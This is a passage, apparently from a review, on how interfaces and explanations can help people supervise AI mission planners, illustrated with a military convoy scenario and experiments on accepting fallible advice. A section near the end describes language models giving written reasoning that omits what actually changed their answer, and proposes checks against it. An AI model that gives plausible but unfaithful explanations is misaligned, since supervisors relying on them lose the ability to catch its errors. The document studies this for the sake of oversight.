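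The situation reports are also weaker evidence of awareness than they seem. The simulation paused while officers prepared each report, and they could search the screens for up to five minutes, so the reports measure how quickly officers could find information more than what they had noticed during the battle. The reports of critical information are better evidence because the battle continued while officers made them. RAPTOR users made these reports 70 seconds faster on average, which could matter a great deal to a unit driving towards a closing bridge.

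Better information did not clearly lead to faster decisions. Every officer chose the right course of action, and each simulation had only one, so Hall suggests that the choice may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the groups. In the raid, officers with the comparison interface decided sooner than those using RAPTOR. Hall suggests that they may have made up their minds early because they had all been deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. But at least seven of the eight RAPTOR users had been deployed there too, so this explains little of the difference.

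Officers also estimated how accurate their situation reports were. RAPTOR users estimated 94% on average and were right on 98% of items. Officers with the comparison interface were right on only 54% and considerably overestimated their accuracy, which would give them little reason to check the situation again.

The experiment compared the whole of RAPTOR with a different interface. Officers could use the plan review mode, but the results don't show what it contributed or whether it helped anyone notice a departure from plan. There was also no AI planner. Officers worked from written orders with three courses of action that the researchers had prepared, and no software gave them bad advice. The study therefore supports presenting information graphically, but it provides little evidence about supervising an AI planner.

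An earlier study that Hall describes comes a little closer to testing plan comparison. Bennett, Posey and Shattuck (2008) gave officers either a basic or an enhanced version of RAPTOR and questioned them at six critical points in a battle. Officers with the enhanced version mentioned the plan 52 times, compared with 26 for those with the basic version. They were evidently thinking about the plan more, but a person can mention a plan without noticing that the battle has departed from it.

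Three of RAPTOR's users said that some bars were hard to read when the bar and its background were the same colour. The force-ratio display got the lowest rating, though still 4 out of 5. Five officers thought it took up too much space, and two said the ratio was more useful for planning a battle than for fighting one.

### Catching up after looking away

A supervisor who spends five minutes on the radio may come back to a map that looks much the same as before, even if several units have moved or stopped. RAPTOR's slider and TADMUS's track profile both deal with this by replaying what happened.

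Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John, who studied displays for the US Navy, ran experiments in which people monitored aircraft on a screen and had to pick out significant changes, including after interruptions. A high-speed replay did little to help people catch up, despite its appeal as an idea. A software-compiled list of changes, each linked to the aircraft on the map, worked better. This makes sense because a person watching a replay still has to spot the changes, and several may happen at once.

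Their displays recorded changes, and most changes in a mission are part of the plan, so a list for the supervisor of an AI planner should put departures from the plan first. For a supervisor returning after five minutes away, the most useful entry would be "Convoy 8 minutes late at A; will miss bridge by 3", with the convoys that arrived on time further down or hidden. The TADMUS prototype usefully listed alerts by how long ago they had happened instead of by clock time, because officers wanted to know how old an alert was.

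### Map or timeline

*Adding higher-order situation awareness components to a platoon commander's battle management system* (Ekkelenkamp, 2021) describes a Dutch prototype with a much smaller screen. It runs on a large smartphone that the Dutch Ministry of Defence had given its platoon commanders. The phone is called the Raptor but is unrelated to the US prototype. Ekkelenkamp added software that checks whether the platoon's sections have departed from their plan, predicts the risk of friendly fire, and warns when a section approaches a place where a roadside bomb is likely.

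People who tried it thought the new functions would be useful. They liked being able to understand the situation at a glance and see how it would affect the rest of the mission. The thesis's summary reports these opinions and recommends further development. It gives no figures for how quickly or reliably commanders noticed that a section had left its route.

Drawing the plan over a map works well for showing that a section has taken the wrong road, but less well for showing delays, because a map shows distance rather than time. At 30 kilometres an hour, an eight-minute delay puts the section four kilometres behind its planned position. On a rough track at six kilometres an hour, the same delay makes a gap of only 800 metres, which is easy to overlook even though the section has lost just as much time before the bridge closes.

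A timeline, unlike a map, shows every eight-minute delay at the same length, but a convoy that is on schedule and two kilometres off its route will look fine on it. Supervisors therefore need both views, linked so that selecting a late arrival on the timeline also highlights the convoy on the map. Both views should also highlight differences between plans. RAPTOR used colour on the map to show what would change under another course of action but did not do so on the timetable, and three officers asked for the changes to stand out there as well.

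Adding planned positions also doubles the number of icons. RAPTOR's designers already worried that showing every vehicle would clutter the map. One solution is to draw the planned position only for units that have used up most of their slack through delay or that the supervisor selects.

### Present delay or future consequence

A display could show the convoy's present delay or its projected arrival at the bridge, which matters more but is less certain. A timeline can show both. It would have a mark for the planned arrival at minute 70, a solid line for the bridge closing at minute 75, and a bar for the projected arrival. The bar would run from minute 78, if the convoy returns to its planned pace, to minute 89, if mud keeps slowing it. The whole bar is to the right of the line, so the supervisor can see that the convoy will be late in either case and that someone has to act. If the bar crossed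 the line, it would be worth calling the convoy first to find out what caused the delay.

The display should keep showing the convoy's last reported position and the time of that report beside the bar, so the supervisor can tell when the projection is out of date.

### Always visible or on request

Designers can save space by hiding details until the supervisor asks for them. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025), an experiment with an Army map display, suggests that hiding them has a drawback. Software identified targets on the map and gave the probability that each identification was correct. One design printed the probability on a label beside the target. The other showed a dot, and users had to move the cursor over it to see the details. The researchers ran a simulated battle and paused it at decision points to test what people understood.

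People understood the situation best with the labels, which didn't require them to remember to move the cursor. The study had few users and compared only these two ways of showing uncertainty. It also dealt with uncertainty about what a target was, and uncertainty about whether a plan will work may be harder to put on a label. But the result makes sense for departures too, because a supervisor who doesn't know that the convoy is late has no reason to move the cursor over it.

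Pop-up windows can also hide what the supervisor needs to see. In Hall's comparison interface, large report windows covered the map. The TADMUS designers arranged their panels side by side so that none could cover important data. Permanent labels can clutter the map, and 50 of them would be too hard to read. It seems best to keep the size and consequence of each serious departure on the screen and let the supervisor open the supporting details. Deciding which departures are serious enough for this is largely the same as deciding when to give an alert.

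### When a machine made the plan

Operators can compare a machine's behavior with its plan only if the display shows the machine's planned actions. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, worked on an Army display for controlling robotic vehicles. The existing version drew a line from the vehicle to its destination and left out the route it would take, so a supervisor could easily think a vehicle had gone astray when it was following a planned detour around a city.

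The researchers added the full route to the display and asked people to draw where they thought the vehicle would go. They measured the area between each drawing and the path the vehicle actually took. In nearly all trials, this area was smaller when people could see the full route. This is unsurprising, because they had little left to predict. Still, showing the route is a simple improvement, and without it a supervisor can't tell whether the vehicle has left its plan or is taking a planned detour.

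The planner's goals can be harder to see than its route. Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, studied the problem for a US Navy programme in which software planned missions for unmanned vehicles. Experts sometimes questioned the software's plans and had trouble understanding how it had produced them. The researchers attribute this to differences between the commander's goals and the software's. The two share the goals that the commander has entered, such as finding threats in an area. But the commander may also want to avoid alerting the enemy and never have said so, while programmers may have built in a preference for saving fuel. The commander could then notice a departure that the software doesn't detect, or the software could flag one where the commander sees no problem.

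If this is right, asking experts what they want on the screen may make matters worse, because they will ask for information about their own goals and the display will leave out the goals built into the software. Linegang and colleagues proposed an ecological display that would show both sets of goals. A blue boundary on the map marks where the enemy could detect a vehicle, and a red one marks where the vehicle could be lost to enemy weapons, bad weather or lack of fuel. The supervisor can open the red boundary to see which of these dangers applies to each part.

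Suppose the planner sends an aircraft on a long detour around a blue area. Late in the mission, the commander may no longer care about secrecy and be willing to cross it. On an ordinary map, the detour would look odd because the supervisor couldn't see what the route was avoiding. If the display shows the area's boundary, the supervisor can see the reason for the detour and change the instruction.

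This is the only design here made specifically for supervising an automated planner, and the researchers had not tested it in an experiment. They showed it to several groups of experts. Those who knew the Navy's planning software were generally positive, while others objected to the way it grouped different kinds of information. The researchers decided which criticisms to act on and which to set aside for now by using their theory, which predicts that people will dislike features that reflect the software's goals. That may be reasonable, but it could also lead them to keep a feature that is simply confusing. Finding out would require measuring whether supervisors catch more bad plans with the boundaries than without them.

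## Generating explanations of recommendations

When the ammunition convoy is going to miss the bridge, an AI planner may recommend another route. The supervisor will usually want to know why before deciding whether to accept it. Software that answers simple questions about its own behaviour has existed for decades.

van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe a US Army training game called Full Spectrum Command. The player was a captain in charge of about 120 computer-controlled soldiers. After a mission, the player could replay it, click on a soldier and pick a question from a menu. If the question was about the platoon's mission, the soldier might answer that the platoon was clearing a building in two steps, securing the perimeter and then assaulting. Other questions covered the mission's progress and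 the platoon's organisation, casualties and ammunition.

The game took these answers from a log of the tasks it had assigned. It could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?", because its programmers had stored the order of the steps without the reason for it. An Army evaluation of the game did not specifically test the explanations, so we don't know whether they helped players learn.

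### Three levels of information

The supervisor of an AI planner has harder questions: what the planner proposes and why, why it doesn't propose something else, what it assumes, what it predicts will happen, and why it has changed its plan.

Suppose a puncture has again delayed the convoy, so that it reaches checkpoint A at minute 38. It will then reach B at minute 68 and the bridge three minutes after the bridge closes. The planner recommends turning off at B and crossing at a ford instead. The ford is 12 minutes from B and the battalion is another eight minutes beyond it, so the convoy would arrive at minute 88, two minutes before the battalion's deadline.

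Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, divide the information a supervisor needs into three levels, adapted from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. For this recommendation, they could read as follows:

- Level 1, what the planner is doing and proposes to do: "Convoy 8 minutes late at A. Goal: ammunition to the battalion by minute 90. Proposal: at B, turn for the ford instead of the bridge."
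- Level 2, its reasons and the constraints it considered: "At planned pace, the convoy reaches the bridge 3 minutes after it closes. Loaded trucks can use the ford if the water is below 70 centimetres. Engineers measured 60 centimetres at minute 5."
- Level 3, what it expects to happen and how sure it is: "Expected arrival: minute 88. Ammunition arrives on time in 90 of 100 simulated runs. In most of the others, a truck gets stuck in the ford."

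In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 of the information may be enough when time is short. Here the convoy is still half an hour from B, so the supervisor has time to read level 2 and notice that the depth measurement is 33 minutes old, which may be the most important fact on the screen if it has been raining.

Chen and colleagues also reviewed research on presenting uncertainty. Although the findings conflict, Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities. They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success rather than failure, because people tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss. Showing only the chance of success could make a serious failure easy to overlook, so it seems sensible to add what would go wrong, as in the level 3 example.

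More information should sometimes reduce trust. If the convoy arrived on time in only 40 of 100 runs, a good display would make the supervisor trust the recommendation less. The model is a guide for designers, and experiments comparing its levels came later. It also does not specify how software should work out the reasons for a recommendation. Researchers have developed several methods for doing this.

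### Tracing a step to its goal

The simplest method is to record the purpose of each step while making the plan. It works like this:

1. When the planner adds a step, it stores a link to the larger task that the step serves.
2. When the supervisor asks about a step, the software follows the links up to the commander's goal.
3. It puts the result into a sentence.

For the convoy, this might give "The convoy turns for the ford in order to cross the river, in order to bring the battalion ammunition by minute 90." Full Spectrum Command stored links of this kind by breaking "clear building" down into tasks for each floor and room and recording each task's parent.

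Software can also test whether a step has a purpose by removing it and checking whether the plan still reaches the goal. If the plan still does, the step was either unnecessary or served a goal that nobody had entered.

The National Academies committee notes that a full trace of a long plan may give people more detail than they want or rely on reasoning they don't understand. A short trace leaves out something more important. It shows that the ford is a way across the river, which the supervisor already knows, but not why the planner chose it over the bridge.

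### Comparing the plan with an alternative

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one option rather than another. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an old story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, he replied that the money was there. This explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed them rather than earning a living.

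Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions about them. The researchers classified about 90% of the questions as contrastive. The largest group, 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan. Another 35 were about why the planner had chosen one action instead of another.

Their method answers such questions by making a second plan. For the convoy, the steps would be:

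1. The supervisor asks, "Why take the ford rather than the bridge?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint: the convoy must cross by the bridge.
3. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem, and the same planner solves it again.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan is valid under the original rules.
5. The screen shows the two plans side by side and highlights the differences.
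6. The supervisor accepts a plan or asks another question about either of them.

With the bridge as a requirement, the planner has to make the convoy drive faster. Going about 11% faster would cut the 40 minutes of planned driving from A to the bridge to 36 minutes, and the convoy would arrive at minute 74. The battalion is ten minutes from the bridge. The percentages below, like the 90% in the level 3 message, are invented; real ones would have to come from simulations.

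| | Ford (recommended) | Bridge (supervisor's alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after A | As planned | 11% faster |
| Reaches the river | Minute 80 | Minute 74, one minute before closing |
| Reaches the battalion | Minute 88 | Minute 84 |
| Ammunition arrives by minute 90 | 90% of runs | 65% of runs |
| Main risk | A truck gets stuck | The convoy misses the bridge and has to go back to the ford |

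If the convoy reached the bridge at minute 76 and found it closed, it would need 15 more minutes to get to the ford and another eight to reach the battalion, arriving at minute 99. The explanation could be "The bridge is four minutes quicker if the convoy reaches it in time. If it doesn't, the ammunition will be about nine minutes late."

The supervisor may still choose the bridge. If the battalion is about to run out of ammunition, four minutes could be worth the risk. Krarup and colleagues accept that people may still prefer their own plan, and treat the process as a negotiation. They report that users in a second study quickly reached the plans they wanted.

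Replanning can also reveal consequences that are hard to guess from the original plan. In the paper's warehouse example, a robot prepares a shelf long before another robot needs it, which seems unnecessarily early. When the software replans so that the first robot waits at least eight minutes, that robot gets in the other's way and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later.

But the method can only add restrictions. Suppose the supervisor asks what would happen if the engineers kept the bridge open until minute 80. The convoy could then cross at minute 78 at its planned pace and reach the battalion at minute 88, as early as it would by the ford and with no risk of getting stuck. This may be the best option, but the software would reject it because the bridge closes at minute 75 under the original rules. The supervisor also needs a way to change the planner's assumptions.

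The planner may also satisfy a constraint in a useless way. If the supervisor asks why no scout vehicle goes ahead, the new plan might send one out and call it straight back. Krarup and colleagues recognise the problem and leave a solution for future work.

### When the planner finds no alternative

Replanning was usually fast. In tests with 840 computer-generated questions, the median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every problem. But for 86 questions, the planner failed to find a plan within the time limit, which was usually three minutes. The failure rate was highest, at 30 out of 120, for questions that required leaving out an action, the type people had asked most often in the first study.

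If the planner returns no alternative, a supervisor may conclude that none exists, when the planner may only have run out of time. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous change, such as a vehicle that chooses a road and burns fuel along it. No method can always determine whether a plan exists for such systems, so Sarwar uses a separate analysis to try to prove, within set bounds, that there is none. A display should distinguish "The convoy cannot reach the bridge in time" from "No bridge plan found in three minutes", because in the second case it may be worth asking a staff officer to look for one.

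### Finding the source of a disagreement

Sometimes the supervisor and the planner disagree because they have different information. Model reconciliation looks for the smallest difference in information that accounts for the disagreement. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines such an explanation as a change to the human's model of the task that makes the planner's best plan also the best plan in that model.

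Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the example of a mobile robot that tucks in its arm before moving. This looks pointless to someone who doesn't know that the robot could fall over with its arm out. The explanation is that the robot has to tuck in its arm before it can move. It leaves out that tucking in the arm lowers the robot's body and that the body has to be low. The person doesn't know these things either, but the plan makes sense without them.

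In symbols, the software looks for the smallest set of changes E for which:

C(plan, M + E) = C*(M + E)

M is the supervisor's model, M + E is that model after the changes, C is the cost of the recommended plan, and C* is the lowest cost any plan could have. When C equals C*, the supervisor has no reason to prefer another plan.

Suppose the supervisor and the planner disagree about three facts. The supervisor thinks the bridge closes at minute 90, the ford is 50 centimetres deep and the convoy has ten trucks. The planner has minute 75, 60 centimetres and nine trucks. If both want the best chance of delivering on time, the bridge looks better to the supervisor. The software would then:

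1. Start with the supervisor's three facts.
2. Change one fact at a time to the planner's value, and work out the best plan after each change.
3. Try pairs of changes if no single change makes the ford the best plan, and then all three.
4. Report the first set of changes that works.

Of the three differences, only changing the closing time would rank the ford above the bridge, so the explanation is "The bridge closes at minute 75, not minute 90." The software leaves out the depth and the number of trucks because changing either would not affect the ranking.

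It could instead have reported only the differences that concern actions in the recommended plan. This is easy to calculate, but that explanation would cover the ford and the trucks but leave out the bridge, which is what the disagreement is about. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, points out that such explanations ensure the person sees that the plan can be carried out, but not that it is the best one.

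The shortest explanation can also become invalid when the supervisor learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore describe a longer one, which covers enough of the differences between the supervisor's model and the planner's that correcting the rest cannot invalidate it.

Finding out what the supervisor believes is the hardest part. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software already has the human's model in the same format as its own, and that the human can plan as well as the machine. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a headquarters. Software could start with the briefing the supervisor received, but it would miss anything the supervisor learned from a conversation in the corridor. Krarup and colleagues avoid the problem because their software needs only the supervisor's question.

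The method also assumes that the planner is right. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) makes this assumption about the robot's model and describes an explanation in this setting as a request to change the human's model. But the engineers may have radioed the supervisor that they will keep the bridge open until minute 90, and nobody may have updated the planner. A better message would be "The planner has the bridge closing at minute 75. You appear to expect it at minute 90. Which is right?"

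A change of plan should be easier to explain, because the software can store the facts it used for each plan. Suppose the first plan used the bridge and the new one uses the ford. If the only relevant difference is that the convoy reached A at minute 38 instead of minute 30, the late arrival is the reason for the change. If none of the facts has changed, the planner may have searched for longer or produced a different answer by chance, and the supervisor should know that.

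### A test with ship's officers

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) describe software that steers a boat away from other vessels, while a human supervisor approves its manoeuvre or takes over. They tested contrastive explanations with people familiar with this kind of work.

The planner simulates many combinations of course and speed and gives each one penalties, including for collision risk, breaking international collision-avoidance rules, and departing from the intended course or speed. It chooses the combination with the lowest total penalty. The explanation compares this choice with staying on the original route and with one other manoeuvre, such as turning the other way. For each comparison, the software finds the penalty that the chosen manoeuvre reduces most and describes it in terms a navigator would use, such as how close the vessels would come.

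Suppose the proposed turn has a collision cost of 2 and a course cost of 3, while the original route has a collision cost of 20 and a course cost of 0. The totals are 5 and 20. The explanation would mention the collision risk, where the turn lowers the cost by 18, and leave out the detour. This keeps the explanation short, but by design it always omits the advantages of the rejected manoeuvre, which a supervisor looking for a reason to object might want to know. However, the planned courses and speeds were on the screen, so the officers could see some of the proposed manoeuvre's disadvantages.

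To give the supervisor time to think, the software predicted the traffic in five-second steps until it found the point where the planner would first change course or speed. It then showed the explanation before the boat got there. A map showed the proposed course, the original route and the alternative, next to a table of planned courses and speeds and information about the other vessels.

Four experienced mariners took part, all of whom held or had held senior deck officer certificates. Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The mariners watched four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions, two with one other vessel and two with several. They could pause and rewind the videos before writing down whether they accepted the manoeuvre. Afterwards they rated the explanations on six scales from 0 to 10 and answered open questions.

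All four officers accepted the recommended manoeuvre in the first two encounters. Three rejected it in the third, where two vessels were approaching head-on, and one rejected it in the fourth. In total, they accepted 12 of the 16 recommendations.

The three who rejected the manoeuvre in the third encounter wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose an alternative that would break one of the collision rules. The planner could not call another ship, so comparing its own candidate manoeuvres could not have settled their objection. One officer who accepted the proposal in the same encounter said that having an alternative to compare it with had helped.

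The officers generally found the explanations useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough to decide whether to accept a manoeuvre, partly because the screen lacked the charts, radar tools and camera view they were used to. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the planned course was clear from the map. Another thought they could save time when several ships were involved.

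The researchers had chosen the alternative, but three of the four officers wanted to choose it themselves. One said that slowing down was a poor comparison because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest letting people request them.

The paper calls the explanations effective, but four officers' opinions are weak evidence, and the researchers warn that the system's novelty may have made the ratings more favourable. The officers never did the task without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations changed any decision. There was also no agreed correct answer, so the rejections could have been good seamanship or mistakes. The simulation gave the planner perfect knowledge of where the other vessels were, and those vessels never changed course. The study is most useful for its design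 findings, especially that officers want to choose the comparison and may object for reasons outside the planner's model.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The maritime explanations came from the costs that the planner had used to choose the manoeuvre. This made them faithful, meaning that they reflected what produced the recommendation, even though they left things out. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to the reader, without being faithful.

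A faithful explanation can reveal faults that are otherwise hard to see. Early versions of Full Spectrum Command explained what squads and smaller teams were doing as well as platoons. These explanations showed that some of the behaviour did not follow Army doctrine, which players couldn't tell by watching the soldiers. The developers removed the explanations for squads and smaller teams, partly for that reason and partly to keep players focused on the platoons. Removing them may do little harm in a game, but the supervisor of a real planner would need to know about such faults.

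van Lent and colleagues suggested building a planner that works out its actions from basic principles and explains them by retracing the same process. The behaviour and the explanation would then be guaranteed to match. But both could still be wrong. When the Air Force tool proposed an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, an explanation that the weapon was available, in range and effective against the target might have been perfectly faithful. The supervisor would have had a better chance of spotting the mistake if the explanation had also listed the conditions the planner had checked, because weather would have been missing from the list.

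A language model that writes a plan as prose may have no explicit planning model from which to derive an explanation. It generates its reasons as text too, and they may leave out something that influenced the recommendation. For example, if a briefing document mentions that the colonel likes the ford, the language model might recommend the ford because of that remark but give the bridge's closing time as the reason.

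Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested for this kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and found that, in most cases where a model changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning did not mention the hint. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the questions were not military plans, but the result shows that reasoning can look complete and still omit what changed the answer.

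Later work in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was more encouraging. When a hint was complicated enough that a model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning usually showed that the model had used it. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative about a long scheduling calculation than about a quick choice between two routes. It can be useful evidence, but a supervisor shouldn't treat it as a full record of what caused the recommendation.

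### What a supervisor can check instead

A supervisor can check many of the claims in a recommendation without knowing how the planner arrived at it. If the recommendation depends on the bridge closing at minute 75, the display should link to the engineers' report and show the report's time. The supervisor can then see whether the report exists, whether it gives minute 75 as the closing time, and whether a later message has replaced it.

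Separate software can check the constraints, as in step 4 of Krarup and colleagues' method. It can add up the driving times, compare the fuel needed with the fuel available, and look for roads the convoy is not allowed to use. This works no matter how the planner produced the plan, if someone has put the plan and the rules into a form the software can read. But if the software uses the planner's data, it will repeat any errors in that data.

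Staff can also test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Debrief, an earlier military system that van Lent and colleagues describe, did something similar for simulated pilots. It recalled the situation at the time of a decision, changed parts of it, and checked which changes led to a different decision. For the convoy, staff could change the bridge's closing time to minute 90 and ask for a new plan. The bridge should now be the better route, so if a language model still recommends the ford, its stated reason probably doesn't fully explain its choice. Staff should repeat the test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. They won't have time to test every recommendation in a battle, but it would be sensible to run such tests before using a planner on a mission.

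The supervisor can check the planner's predictions during the mission. The ford is 12 minutes from B and the battalion is eight minutes further on, so the convoy has to reach B by minute 70 to deliver the ammunition by minute 90. The planner expects it there at minute 68. If the convoy hasn't reached B by minute 70, the supervisor should ask for a new plan, even if the reasons for the old one were convincing.

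## Whether explanations help supervisors reject wrong recommendations

The test with ship's officers could not show whether explanations help people catch bad advice, because it had no agreed right answers. To find out, researchers need to use recommendations they know are right or wrong, and count separately how often people accept wrong ones and how often they reject right ones.

### Counting both errors

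Suppose an AI planner makes 100 recommendations, 75 correct and 25 wrong. The table shows an invented supervisor's decisions with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 75 | 60 (80%) | 70 (93%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 25 | 13 (52%) | 15 (60%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 25 | 12 (48%) | 10 (40%) |
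| Right decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 80 |

With explanations, the supervisor makes eight more right decisions but also accepts two more wrong recommendations. If a study reported only the rise in right decisions from 72% to 80%, readers would not see that more wrong recommendations were accepted.

Signal detection theory splits the change into sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is the d′ used earlier for alerts, with the share of correct recommendations accepted (A) as the hit rate and the share of wrong ones accepted (B) as the false-alarm rate. Bias is how inclined the supervisor is to accept a recommendation, whether or not it is correct:

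c = −[z(A) + z(B)] / 2

d′ is 0.84 − 0.05 = 0.79 without explanations and 1.50 − 0.25 = 1.25 with them. The value of c is −0.45 without explanations and −0.88 with them, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to accept recommendations.

The explanations therefore made the supervisor better at telling good advice from bad, but also more willing to accept advice of either kind. If sensitivity had risen to 1.25 but bias had stayed at −0.45, the supervisor would have accepted about 64 of the correct recommendations and 11 of the wrong ones, an improvement on both counts. The greater willingness to accept advice added about six more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones.

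Overall accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. A supervisor who accepted all 100 recommendations without reading them would make 75 right decisions, three more than the careful supervisor who had no explanations.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs W and rejecting a correct one costs R, the explanations are worth having when:

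10R > 2W, or W < 5R

A poor route for a supply truck may meet that condition, but a plan that sends a crew within range of an undetected missile battery almost certainly doesn't.

The trade-off also depends on how often the planner is wrong. Suppose the planner gets much worse and only 25 of 100 recommendations are correct, but the supervisor accepts the same shares of good and bad advice as before. The supervisor would make 56 right decisions without explanations and about 53 with them. Explanations that normally help could therefore do harm when the planner performs much worse than usual.

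### Choosing vehicles with fallible advice

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a simulated task in which a person picks one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. Software recommends one vehicle as Plan A and offers the other as Plan B. The better choice depends on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and each factor has a percentage weight. Rain, storms and other conditions along the route change these figures.

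Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to an aircraft's journey, but the software adds only 10. A less detailed display shows only the software's final travel time, so the participant has to recalculate it to find the mistake. A more detailed display shows a storm symbol and the software's 10 minutes on a bar graph, while the map shows the correct 14. If the software has left out the storm altogether, the symbol is missing from the graph. In both cases the participant can spot the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. Researchers call this extra detail transparency, but most of it gives the reasons for a particular recommendation, so the experiments are a fair test of explanations.

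In the 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, described earlier, adding the agent's reasoning improved acceptance of good advice and rejection of bad advice by similar amounts. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, list this experiment among several vehicle-selection studies in which more detail helped people use advice more accurately without slowing their decisions or adding to their workload. But their own experiment did not repeat the improvement in rejecting bad advice.

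In the experiment, 131 undergraduates (average age 20) each made 200 choices, with up to 25 seconds for each. For half the choices, the display showed little more than how the software weighted each factor. For the other half, it also showed the software's calculations. The software's advice was right 75% of the time.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, used a similar task with 193 students and members of the public. Everyone saw at least some of the software's reasoning, and half also saw how it had calculated its scores. The software was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others. Each person made 120 choices and had up to 60 seconds for each. The table gives the results for the less detailed display first.

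| Measure | 75% reliable advice, 25-second limit | 65% or 90% reliable advice, 60-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 86%, then 91% | 88%, then 94% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72%, then 73% | No significant change |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds, then 10.7 | 18.0 seconds, then 13.5 |
| Self-rated workload | 4.5, then 4.2 (out of 10) | 57.6, then 53.0 (out of 100) |

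The extra detail made people faster and slightly reduced their workload in both experiments, perhaps because it came as icons and graphs. Gegoff and colleagues point out that studies that didn't find these benefits have typically explained advice in text, which takes longer to read.

In the experiment with 75% reliable advice, sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 with the more transparent display, and bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39. As in the invented case, participants got better at telling right advice from wrong but also became more inclined to accept advice in general. These effects roughly cancelled out when the advice was wrong, and the average participant accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations with either display. Tatasciore and colleagues write that transparency affected every outcome they measured, but it had no detectable effect on how many wrong recommendations participants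 accepted.

The advice may also have helped little without the extra detail. In 20 practice trials without advice, participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. With advice, they were right about 82% of the time using the less detailed display and about 86% using the more detailed one. The comparison is rough because the practice trials were few and came first. But these participants were on average better at the task than the software advising them, so they had good reason to check its recommendations.

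Gegoff and colleagues found that, with the less detailed display, people with 65% reliable software made less use of good advice than people with 90% reliable software. The more detailed display removed this gap, seemingly by helping people recognise when the less reliable software was right.

The more detailed display did not help people catch the mistakes of software that was usually right. With 90% reliable software, people rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when they had the more detailed display and 67% when they had the less detailed one. People with the more detailed display rejected more wrong recommendations, 76%, when the software was only 65% reliable. Seeing a planner's reasons may therefore do little to help a supervisor catch its mistakes if the planner is usually right.

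Both findings call for some caution. The researchers counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also judged correctly whether the software's information was accurate, so part of the improvement may have come from people spotting harmless errors rather than accepting more good plans. The evidence on rejection is weaker still. Each person with 90% reliable software saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, and there was no statistically significant difference between displays in the effect of reliability.

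### Why people miss mistakes they could see

With the more detailed display, participants could see the software's mistakes by comparing the graph with the map. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with reliable software did this less often. Checking takes effort, and it makes sense to check less when the advice is nearly always right. Decisions were fastest when the software was reliable and the display was detailed, which fits this account. However, the researchers did not record where people looked, so some participants may have read the graph but misunderstood it. They recommend using eye tracking to find out.

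*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) adds to the evidence that checking matters. In this experiment, participants also chose vehicles with advice that was sometimes wrong. Some decisions put more of their money at risk than others, and they could pay a penalty to check the advice with a calculator. When the risk was high, they checked more often, rejected more wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

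A more detailed display did not make supervisors' decisions more accurate or change their workload. With it, they checked less often and no longer spent extra time on high-risk decisions. This saves time, but it means they were using the display in place of an independent check, which is risky if the display repeats the planner's mistakes.

Displaying the software's confidence in its recommendations did not solve the problem. In the experiment with 75% reliable advice, 67 of the 131 participants also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers had told them meant 90% or 60% confident. These labels were accurate, since for each display, five of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 20 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones were wrong.

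The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time or workload, though participants clearly noticed them. Participants rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the software was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of the good advice when the software was somewhat confident, 87% compared with 91%. The lower-confidence label made people warier of all the advice that carried it, but did not significantly change their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

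Tatasciore and colleagues thought a low-confidence label might prompt people to study the software's reasons more closely, which would make the detailed display more useful on trials with that label. They found no sign of this in people's accuracy.

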